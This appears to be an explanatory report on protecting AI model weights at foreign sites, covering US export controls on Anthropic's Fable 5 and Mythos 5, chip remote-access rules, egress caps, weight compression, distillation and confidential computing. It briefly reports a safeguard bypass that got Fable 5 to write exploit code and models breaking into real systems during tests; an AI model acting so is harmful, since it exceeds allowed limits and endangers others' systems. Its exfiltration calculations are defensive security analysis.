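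Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone. Opening an account requires an email address but no proof of nationality. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that location doesn't establish nationality either, because anyone can disguise it with a virtual private network (VPN), and a foreign engineer may work in San Francisco. Business customers made the problem harder, because a company might have built Fable 5 into a tool that hundreds of employees used, and Anthropic would see only the company's account.

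Access came back in stages, and at different times for the two models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | General public | A small number of partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick required a licence for access by foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations | None | The listed organisations |
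| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models | None until the next day | A set of American organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Users worldwide | A set of American organisations, with wider access under discussion |

The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reported that, according to a Reuters source, more than 100 companies and institutions had access. This was a practical way to handle nationality, because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list much more easily than it could check every employee's passport.

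Some accounts got the dates wrong. Tech Jack Solutions first reported in *Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 Suspended* (2026) that Fable 5 returned around 18 or 19 June, in some versions with nationality checks. It withdrew the claim after finding that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. By 1 July the government had dropped the licence requirement for both models, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still working with officials on who else could have Mythos 5, so reports that everything returned that day are too simple.

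A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards triggered the model's suspension. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including a Chinese one and its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these findings are right, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from anyone. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

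Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, caution meant stopping access first and settling the technical argument afterwards. Anthropic replied that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases, since no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass. The government's argument justifies a short pause better than an 18-day one, because Anthropic could compare the reported technique with other models fairly quickly, though officials may have had evidence they didn't share.

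It is also unclear whether the order fitted the law it relied on. Lawfare considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog was more doubtful. A Fable 5 user sees answers but not the weights or the code, so it isn't obvious that Anthropic has "released" the model to that user. The government could have argued that certain answers contained controlled technology, but Lutnick's letter named the models and didn't identify any such answers. If using a model does count as receiving an export, then serving a region from abroad, which best protects weights from theft, does not avoid export controls.

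In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, report malicious activity, and give officials earlier access to important new models for testing. These commitments mostly concern misuse by customers and would do little to stop someone from copying the weights.

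A developer that wants to avoid a complete shutdown next time could verify its business customers in advance and keep a record of which organisations, and which of their staff, use each model. This costs money and creates another store of sensitive personal data. It would also help only customers whom the government is willing to exempt. (The later section on credentials explains how a developer cuts off access technically.)

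### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The rule that abolished the weight control, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, mainly concerns who uses American chips in foreign data centres. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China fell, partly because data centres in those four countries were serving Chinese customers.

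Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives restricted companies more than a certain amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, an American list of arms-embargoed countries. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

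The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's speed and takes into account how many bits each calculation uses. Nvidia's H100 chip scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

Only the computing power that restricted companies can use counts towards the threshold. Suppose a data centre in Thailand has 10,000 H100s and rents 500 to the Singapore subsidiary of one Chinese company and 300 to another Chinese company. Those 800 chips provide about 12.8 million TPP, which puts the data centre over the threshold. If it rented the two companies only 600 chips in total, it would be under the threshold, however many it rented to unrestricted customers. The rule adds up "linked data centres", so the 800 chips would still exceed the threshold if they were split between two buildings that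 work as one system.

This is a low limit for the industry. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The new rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those of online shops, but not systems that generate new content. A supplier that uses the exemption has to report the arrangement.

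Data centre operators must know their customers to comply with the rule. Chip suppliers must obtain information about the operator's customer checks, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the operator doesn't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers should keep records of these checks and must tell the recipient that a later change of use may need permission.

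An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving a restricted company above the threshold after the chips have arrived, because this counts as an in-country transfer even though the chips have not moved. This applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Existing sites that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

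AI developers can fall under the rule because of who their customers are. According to Holland & Knight, the bureau also applies it when an unrestricted customer uses the data centre to train or provide models for a restricted company. An American developer that runs its model on rented chips in Malaysia and sells the service to a Chinese group's local subsidiary may therefore create a problem for its host. The developer should expect the host to ask who its customers are, and will have to decide how much to disclose. A customer list is sensitive, especially if it includes government bodies or companies that a local intelligence service would like to watch.

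The bureau argues that renting a chip gives a Chinese company much the same advantage as buying it, so similar limits should apply to both. That argument is reasonable, but the bureau's legal position is weaker. It had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The bureau now maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal since 2023, for example where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, and it urges companies in that position to report themselves. The National Law Review article mocks the bureau for presenting a new rule as one that had existed all along.

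A data centre can comply with this rule without protecting a developer's weights. It could turn away every Chinese customer, keep perfect records and still let a technician copy the weights. The rule's customer checks may make it harder for a hostile company to rent machines next to the developer's, but the rule doesn't require anyone to encrypt weights or limit what leaves the building.

The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the supplier submits monthly reports. An American developer can therefore equip a site in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian partner can, which gives the developer another reason to run the site itself.

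### The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets much better terms. On 10 July 2026 the bureau announced that it would move the country into Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. It also approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The bureau cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also mentioned a May 2025 agreement in which the UAE promised matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

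The November rule narrowed the UAE's favourable treatment but did not end it. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, while Legal 500 concludes that the country is still treated favourably. Both are right, because most shipments now need a licence but the bureau will normally grant it. No licence is needed when the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. Approved companies must still obey the limits on serving restricted customers. For example, an approved Emirati data centre would need permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, just as any other data centre would.

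G42, a large Emirati technology group, runs American chips under export conditions in facilities it calls "regulated technology environments". These facilities need physical controls, such as guarded halls and an inventory of every chip by serial number, to make the hardware hard to remove. Physical controls do not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet, so the operator also needs access controls. It has to check who owns its customers, restrict administrators' accounts and keep logs that an outsider can inspect.

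Supporters see this as a way to keep a partner using American technology while monitoring where the chips go. Critics in Congress have worried since at least 2024 about G42's past dealings with Chinese companies. The controls address that worry if outsiders can check them, which an inspector can do by counting chips and comparing the customer list with the logs.

US approval to ship chips to the UAE doesn't establish that a foreign developer's weights would be safe from the host or its government. American officials designed the arrangement to keep chips away from third countries, chiefly China. A developer that wants to place weights in the UAE should ask separately who holds the decryption keys, whether the operator's staff can access a running model, and what would happen if an Emirati authority ordered them to do so.

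### Europe's duty to protect models

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to what the American weight control was meant to do. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the abandoned American threshold. The Act's introductory text includes leaks, unauthorized access and model theft among the dangers to consider.

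This duty applies to any developer that offers such a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The article doesn't limit the duty to physical infrastructure in Europe, so on a plain reading, an American company that sells its model in France must also protect the copy it keeps in the Gulf. The duty also covers weights that never leave the country where the developer trained them because, unlike an export licence, it doesn't depend on a border crossing.

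"Adequate" is vague, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives some detail. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop and choose protections to match. The measures it lists include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, so a developer must know how many copies its regional partners hold. The Code also lists encryption in storage and transit, checks on insiders and, once the technology is suitable, confidential computing.

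Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the Code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download. For other models, the developer must keep the protections in place until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Closing a regional site therefore doesn't end the duty if a disk holding the weights is still there.

The Code is less demanding about foreign governments. It requires every signatory to plan for insiders and non-state outside attackers, and beyond these only for attackers that the developer expects. That gives a company some room to argue that it never promised to withstand a state. The argument is hard to sustain for a site in a high-risk region, where the local government may be the most obvious attacker to expect.

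## Limiting outbound network traffic

A developer that places weights in a high-risk region has to plan for an intruder who reaches them. The intruder still has to get the weights out, and their size makes that harder to do over a network. Developers take advantage of this by permitting only a few outgoing connections and by setting an egress cap, a limit on how much data per second may leave a secured environment. Neither control prevents someone from physically removing a disk.

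### Permitting only the connections a site needs

A site that holds weights should use a firewall, a device that filters traffic between networks, to refuse every outgoing connection that the developer hasn't listed in advance. Engineers call this "deny by default". Most office networks instead let computers contact almost any address on the internet and block a few dangerous ones.

The list of allowed outbound connections can be short for a site that only runs a finished model. The site has to return answers to the gateway that handles customers' requests, send logs to a monitoring system, and fetch updates from a few named servers. It doesn't need email, web browsing or file-sharing services. Connections between machines inside the site should also be limited to those they need. For example, a machine that handles billing doesn't need to contact one that stores weights.

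A firewall at the internet boundary is not enough in a rented cloud, because a file copied from one customer's storage to another's within the same cloud may never cross that boundary. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it uses the cloud's own policy settings to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. It also rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the request carries valid credentials.

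A list of permitted connections works only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, having reached the internet because of a configuration error in another company's test environment. The developer should therefore keep testing that forbidden connections are blocked. When engineers change Anthropic's infrastructure, automatic tests check that machines that should not be able to exchange traffic can't. In a building where the host manages some of the network equipment, it makes sense to repeat the tests on a schedule as well, because the host may change something without telling the developer.

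The remaining connections also need protection, because an attacker with no other way out can concentrate on the software that guards them. The July 2026 breach of an OpenAI sandbox, a closed environment for testing AI agents, showed that even a single permitted path can be a target.

### How an egress cap works

An egress cap normally limits bits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) lets out up to 108 gigabytes a day. The developer has to set the limit high enough for the busiest moment of the day, which leaves much of the capacity unused at night. Suppose a site peaks at 10 Mbit/s but averages 1 Mbit/s, or about 11 gigabytes a day. A thief could use the other 97 gigabytes to remove a two-terabyte model in three weeks. If the developer also limits the daily total to 15 gigabytes, the thief has only about 4 gigabytes a day to use, and the same theft takes almost 16 months.

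Where the cap is enforced matters as much as its size. A cap in the server's own software is weak because an intruder who controls the server can switch it off. A cap on a separate device that all outgoing traffic must pass through is better, and a link whose hardware can't exceed the cap is better still. The cap also has to apply to the site's total outgoing traffic, because 200 servers that may each send 1 Mbit/s can together send two terabytes in about 22 hours.

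In a host's building, the developer should own the device that limits outbound traffic and keep it in the developer's own locked cage. Otherwise the host can reconfigure the device or run a second cable around it.

When traffic exceeds the cap, the device can slow it down, discard the excess or close the connection. Slowing traffic keeps the service running, but staff may not notice that anything is wrong. Closing the connection stops a theft quickly but also stops the service, and a harmless surge in demand could trigger the closure. A developer can combine a fixed cap with an alarm at a lower level, so that staff investigate unusual traffic before it reaches the cap.

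A cap on outgoing traffic mainly burdens the developer's own engineers. It slows any large transfer they need from the site, though not the delivery of new models to it. At 10 Mbit/s, 50 gigabytes of logs take 11 hours to transfer, which is a serious delay if the engineers need them to repair a broken service. They will ask for exceptions, and each exception gives an intruder another way to get data out.

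### Anthropic's controls since May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" egress caps along with the release of Claude Opus 4. They were among more than 100 new security controls, most of which followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic described the caps as more unusual and experimental. Anthropic said its systems could block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was removing weights. It hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected.

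The first, more modest benefit was that the company got better at detecting and responding to intrusions, because setting a cap required it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Any developer opening a regional site would have to do the same work, which is easier before the site has customers.

Anthropic hasn't published its limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It is also unclear how far the caps extend to other companies' data centres. The 2025 document listed controls that outside hosts must match, including multifactor login, audit logs and penetration testing but not egress caps, though the list may not have been complete. A developer that relies on a cap at home should still write one into its contract with a regional host.

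The caps on outbound traffic were still among Anthropic's ten main protections for weights in August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The published version of the company's report withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify them. As in 2025, the protections aren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods, who may matter most in a high-risk region.

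In 2025, Anthropic suggested that it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks. By May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but it built prototypes and ran its usual work in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the project's aims and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It had put most of its effort into the software and had not built physical security to match. That gap would matter more in a building where the host's technicians have keys than at the company's own guarded sites.

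### The SL5 Standard's isolated network

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public design for such a network in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, a draft from March 2026, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

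The design has two layers. An outer network, where staff work and AI systems run experiments, has no connection to the internet. It may span several sites if encrypted links join them, and each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This network contains weight enclaves, isolated areas that hold the only machines with direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility, may run only software that the developer has tested and signed, and must have no direct network connection to any other enclave.

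Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits the outgoing data rate. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as the last line of defence, which should hold even if an intruder has taken over machines inside undetected. Anything too large for the limit must leave on an encrypted disk under physical guard. A developer with a site abroad would therefore have to send a new model there on disks and protect them on the journey.

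The draft recommends reducing the data that must cross the boundary. Machines that handle large amounts of data can sit inside the enclave, where software can summarise results and remove a model's "thinking tokens", the working notes some models write before answering, before anything is sent out. Training one model across several distant sites would be difficult or impossible, since the sites would have to exchange far more data than the cap allows. The draft suggests carrying training updates between sites on disks every day, but calls this speculative.

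Two things limit its use in a high-risk region. First, the whole network is closed to the public. The task force mainly had in mind companies using their best models internally for AI research, so a site that serves paying customers over the internet would not qualify. A developer could still put an enclave and a hardware cap inside an ordinary regional site, but couldn't claim SL5 protection. Second, the draft leaves the speed limits open, since they depend on the size of the model and on how long the defender needs to hold out. According to the draft, the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. Otherwise, developers need other controls.

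### How long the transfer takes

The minimum time for a theft over the network is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave:

minimum transfer time = size ÷ rate

A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. Sending all the weights out at 10 Mbit/s would take 18.5 days. At 100 kilobits per second (kbit/s), it would take about five years.

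A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights first. The table includes a version compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter, a level researchers have tested on a small model.

| Bits per parameter | Total size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | About 5 years |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 1.3 days | 133 days |

These times assume that the thief uses the entire connection. In practice, legitimate traffic takes up part of it, and a careful thief will use only some of the rest to avoid attention.

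A long transfer helps the defender only if someone is looking for it. If the chance of detection on any day is *p* and the theft takes *T* days, the chance it goes unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1% chance of detection each day, a thief who needs 133 days has about a 26% chance of finishing unnoticed. With a 0.1% daily chance, that rises to about 88%. A developer that can't monitor a region well therefore needs a much lower cap on outbound traffic there.

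### When the answers are as large as the model

A developer can't set the cap below what its customers need. A token of English text takes up about 32 bits, so a large site that produces a million tokens per second sends 32 Mbit/s of legitimate text. If someone could replace all of that text with weights, a cap high enough for this site would let them remove the trillion-parameter model's original weights in under six days, or the compressed version in about ten hours.

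The thief couldn't replace all the answers without customers noticing. If the thief could use a tenth of the traffic, the compressed version would take a little over four days to send, which still gives a defender little time to discover the intruder.

Egress caps work much better at a small site, such as a single government department or bank might want. A ministry might have 5,000 employees who each receive ten pages of text from the model per day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* puts this amount of text at 240,000 bits per person. The ministry's total is 1.2 billion bits per day, an average of 14 kbit/s, so a cap of 100 kbit/s would leave plenty of room for busy hours. At that average rate, the answers would take more than 36 years to add up to the size of the uncompressed model. If the machines are in the customer's own building, the cap has to apply to traffic leaving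 the enclave, since the answers may never leave the building.

Transfer times change when a service sends pictures, speech or video. The same paper estimates how much data different kinds of users receive from a service comparable to GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion parameters. It assumes that a thief controls at most 200,000 accounts and can use at most a tenth of the data sent to them. The table gives the transfer times with and without compression to 1/32 of the original size.

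| What each user receives per day | Full-size weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A developer worried about theft in a region could offer only text there, or it could keep the language model's weights on separate machines from those that produce speech and images. With separate machines, the language model needs to send out only text, so the developer can tightly limit its outbound traffic even though the whole service sends much more. The weights of the speech and image models would remain less well protected, but they may also be less valuable.

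### Compression and what the experiments found

Developers routinely compress models, usually by a factor of two to four, to run them more cheaply. They can't compress them much further because the compressed model must work well immediately. A thief can compress a stolen model more, since a poor-quality copy is acceptable if further training can repair it. In their January 2026 paper, Davis Brown and three colleagues set out to measure how much difference this makes.

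The researchers assumed an intruder who already controls a server and can read the decrypted weights but can't enter the building. They compressed two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (about 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters). They then restored each model to its full size and trained it further to recover what it had lost in compression. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

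| Model | Original score | Strongest compression | Middle level | Mildest compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 48.4% (0.58 bits) | 54.9% (1.15 bits) | 55.5% (2.03 bits) |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 48.5% (1.5 bits) | 61.2% (2.26 bits) | 65.5% (3.01 bits) |

At 1.15 bits per parameter, the smaller model was about 14 times smaller than the original (the paper rounds this to 16) and lost only 1.6 percentage points. The repair used one billion tokens of text, roughly 0.01% of what the developer had used to train the model. To check that the repair hadn't just taught the model everything again, the researchers gave the same training to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6%, no better than guessing, so the ability must have survived in the compressed weights.

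The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. The researchers had repaired it with only 50 million tokens, one-twentieth as many, so it is unclear whether larger models are harder to compress or whether this one needed more training, which a determined thief could provide.

The paper also raises the possibility of compressing a model 160 times, to 0.1 bits per parameter. This figure comes from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. The researchers lacked the resources to evaluate the compressed model fully, so the paper doesn't establish whether it would still be useful. If a trillion-parameter model could be compressed this much, transferring it at 10 Mbit/s would take less than three hours.

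The 14-fold result may not hold for frontier models. It comes from a single small model and was measured on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. A thief who wants a frontier model probably wants it to write software or carry out long tasks, where small errors can accumulate. Even so, it would be unwise for a defender to set a cap that assumes the thief must take all 16 bits.

The paper's formula for transfer time multiplies the size of the model by the "compression ratio", which the text defines as the reduction in size. The formula is correct only when the ratio is a fraction, such as the 1/32 used in the paper's appendix. If compression makes the weights 16 times smaller, the transfer time should be divided by 16. Entering 16 instead of 1/16 gives a transfer time 256 times too long, and anyone relying on that result may set the cap far too high.

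### Marking the weights

The researchers also tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. One was to train a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, but the researchers found that a thief could realign them.

The most promising method was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer installed a copy. Computing it for one layer of a model took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after moderate further training. They didn't test whether it would survive an attempt to remove it.

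A developer with several regional sites can give each site's copy of the model its own watermark. If a stolen model appears online, the developer can use the watermark to identify which copy leaked, then investigate that host and shut down its other access. But the developer must first obtain the stolen weights, which it won't be able to do if an intelligence service keeps its copy on a closed network.

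### Checking that answers are really answers

An egress cap limits how much data leaves a site but not what the data contain. Output verification checks whether the model would have produced the answers leaving the site. A machine outside an intruder's control can repeat a sample of requests and compare the results. This makes it harder to hide stolen data in answers, and it works best with a cap.

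If verification cut the share of traffic available to a thief from a tenth to a thousandth at the large site sending 32 Mbit/s of text, removing the compressed weights would take more than a year instead of four days. These shares are only illustrative, but they show how verification could make a cap effective even if it is too high on its own. Verification would not reduce the thief's share to zero, because a model doesn't always give exactly the same answer twice and the checker has to allow for some variation.

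Anthropic has built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic to detect any alteration. Anthropic says this has already caught one extremely rare and harmless error. It has not published results on how well the system withstands attempts to get data past it.

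Verification is harder in a high-risk region. The checking machine needs both the customer's prompt and a copy of the model to repeat a request. If the machine is abroad, the prompts have to leave the country, which the customer or the law may forbid. If it is in the region, the host may be able to interfere with it as well. The developer would then need hardware that the host can't open. The later section on encrypted weights describes such hardware.

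### Small secrets and stolen disks

A typical key passes through a 100 kbit/s limit in less than three milliseconds, so a bandwidth cap does almost nothing to protect credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an intrusion in which criminals used one stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

Anthropic had a similar problem in April 2026, when contractors at companies that label its training data exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights, and an egress cap would not have stopped them because they could use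 the model without taking its weights.

Customer data fall between model weights and credentials in size. A hundred thousand short records might come to 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds to transfer at 10 Mbit/s and a little over two hours at 100 kbit/s. A cap does help against bulk theft. The criminals in Anthropic's misuse report took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, which would have taken at least two and a half years at 100 kbit/s. But a thief facing such a cap can still take just the most valuable records.

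Physically removing data bypasses the network. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte disk in one day moves data at an average of 185 Mbit/s, faster than any cap in this section would allow. The SL5 Standard requires guarded areas that nobody may enter alone and bans wireless devices inside them. It also requires wireless functions in the equipment to be removed or disabled, since a hidden transmitter would create a second way out. A developer can enforce these rules at its own site, but a host that controls the building can ignore them.

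### Distillation through permitted answers

Someone can copy a model through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers, without entering the site. Every answer leaves through the permitted connection, as it would for an ordinary customer.

A distillation attack can succeed with little data. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* defines a successful attack as one that collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as programming, hacking or biology. If each transcript contains 20,000 tokens, 10,000 of them come to about 6.4 billion bits, which would take less than 11 minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s and about 18 hours at 100 kbit/s. A bandwidth cap low enough to stop this would also make the service useless to its customers.

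Some developers therefore change what the answers contain. A model's reasoning is especially useful to someone trying to copy the model because it shows how the model reached its answer. Anthropic has given users a summary of this reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4. When Fable 5 works as an agent, Anthropic also uses a small model to paraphrase most of the text Fable 5 writes between actions. Customers lose some detail that could help them understand the agent's mistakes.

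Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on transcripts from its live service. With the defences in place, those models improved much less at programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. A software fault weakened the paraphrasing on one of its services for a few days after Fable 5's release.

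Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case of distillation involved Fable or Mythos models, the company's strongest line, but none of the hacking, fraud or surveillance cases did. The scale of Alibaba's requests to Claude also suggests that a large copying operation can collect far more than 10,000 transcripts before anyone stops it.

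Limits on individual customers are more useful here than a cap on the whole site. A developer can check who its customers are, restrict how much each may request, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These measures may also make copiers more interested in stealing the weights. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes off easier ways to obtain its models' abilities. A developer that tightens its rules for customers in a region should therefore check that the outbound cap protecting the weights there is low enough.

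## Keeping weights encrypted on machines the host controls

An egress cap slows down a thief who can already read the weights. Confidential computing is the main technology for keeping anyone in the host's building from reading them in the first place. It keeps code and data encrypted in memory, and inaccessible to the machine's operator, while the model is running. It works well against a host's ordinary administrators and most intruders who arrive over the network, but much less well against a host that can open the servers and spend months attacking them.

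### Where ordinary encryption stops

Encryption on disk and in transit stops protecting the weights once the model is running. Chips can't calculate with encrypted numbers at a useful speed, so the server has to keep the decrypted weights in memory.

Inside the server, the main processor (CPU) reads the decrypted weights into main memory and sends them over an internal link to the accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculating. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), each with its own memory. A large model occupies several GPUs, which constantly exchange results over other links. On an ordinary server, the host's system software or a person with physical access can read the weights in main memory and on these links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

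With confidential computing, the CPU sets up an isolated area called a trusted execution environment. It encrypts the area's memory with a key that the host's software never receives, and the GPUs join the area over encrypted links. The host still powers and runs the machine, but an administrator who looks at the protected memory sees only encrypted data.

### A protected start, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on servers that belong to a local data centre company. The developer encrypts the weights in its home country and sends the encrypted file to the region. The decryption key stays on a key service, a server the developer runs at home or in another safe country.

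When the host starts one of its servers, the CPU creates the protected area and measures the software that loads into it. The measurement is a hash, a short string of digits calculated from the software's code. Changing one character of the code produces a different hash, so the host can't secretly add a program that copies the weights.

The software in the protected area then asks the key service for a challenge, a random number that works only once. It also makes a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the first key to lock a message, but only the second can unlock it, and the second never leaves the protected area. The CPU signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and the locking key, and the GPU signs a report about itself. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses the GPU's signing key into the chip, where neither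 software nor the host can read it.

The key service then checks the reports. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the main checks. The key service confirms that the signatures trace back to the manufacturers, that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and that the report was produced for the current challenge, not an earlier one. It also compares the measurement with the values the developer approved. The developer can restrict the key by location, for example to servers at one site. If any check fails, the key service withholds the key.

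If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the server's temporary key and sends it. The host can copy this message but can't decrypt it. The software in the protected area recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights there and passes them to the GPUs. NVIDIA notes that the exchange normally happens once, when the server starts, so it doesn't slow down individual answers.

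| Stage | What the host sees | What the key service sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights arrive | An encrypted file and its size | Nothing |
| CPU measures the software | Usually the software, but no secrets | Nothing |
| Chips sign their reports | The reports | Which chips and software the server has |
| Key service replies | A locked message or a refusal | That this server now has the key |
| Model runs | Power use, and the timing and volume of encrypted traffic | Nothing until the server restarts |

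The developer no longer has to trust the host's administrators, but it still has to trust the companies that made the CPU and GPU, the staff who run the key service, and the software it approved. A measurement proves which software is running but not that the software is free of flaws. If the approved program has a bug that lets a customer's request read the memory, it will still pass every check. A developer that uses Nvidia's service to verify reports must trust that service too.

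Keeping the key service abroad makes the site less reliable. If the connection to the region fails, the model keeps running, but a server that restarts during the outage can't get its key. A second key service in another safe country helps when only one route is down. A copy of the key in the region would solve the problem, but the host could steal it.

Some cloud companies already let customers keep their own keys. In October 2026 CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI servers, announced that customers can do this for stored data and can require attestation before releasing secrets. It was still only planning to protect data in use, and only on selected machines. A developer should ask a host whether it protects data in use or only stored data.

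OPAQUE has run its key exchange on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. But the 91 checks in its public test suite use made-up evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a developer has to repeat the hardware test on the machines it will use.

### Proving where a machine is

A signed report identifies a chip and its software but not the building they are in, so the key service needs other evidence to enforce a location policy.

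The key service can refuse any chip that isn't on an approved list, which the developer's staff compile by recording each chip's identity when they install the servers. This stops a host from sending the encrypted weights to a second site and running them on different machines. It doesn't show whether the approved machines are still where the staff installed them.

Timing can supply part of the missing evidence. If a computer that the developer controls in the region gets an answer within one millisecond, the machine that answered is at most 100 km away, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. That may rule out a move to another country, but the server could still have been moved to a laboratory across the street.

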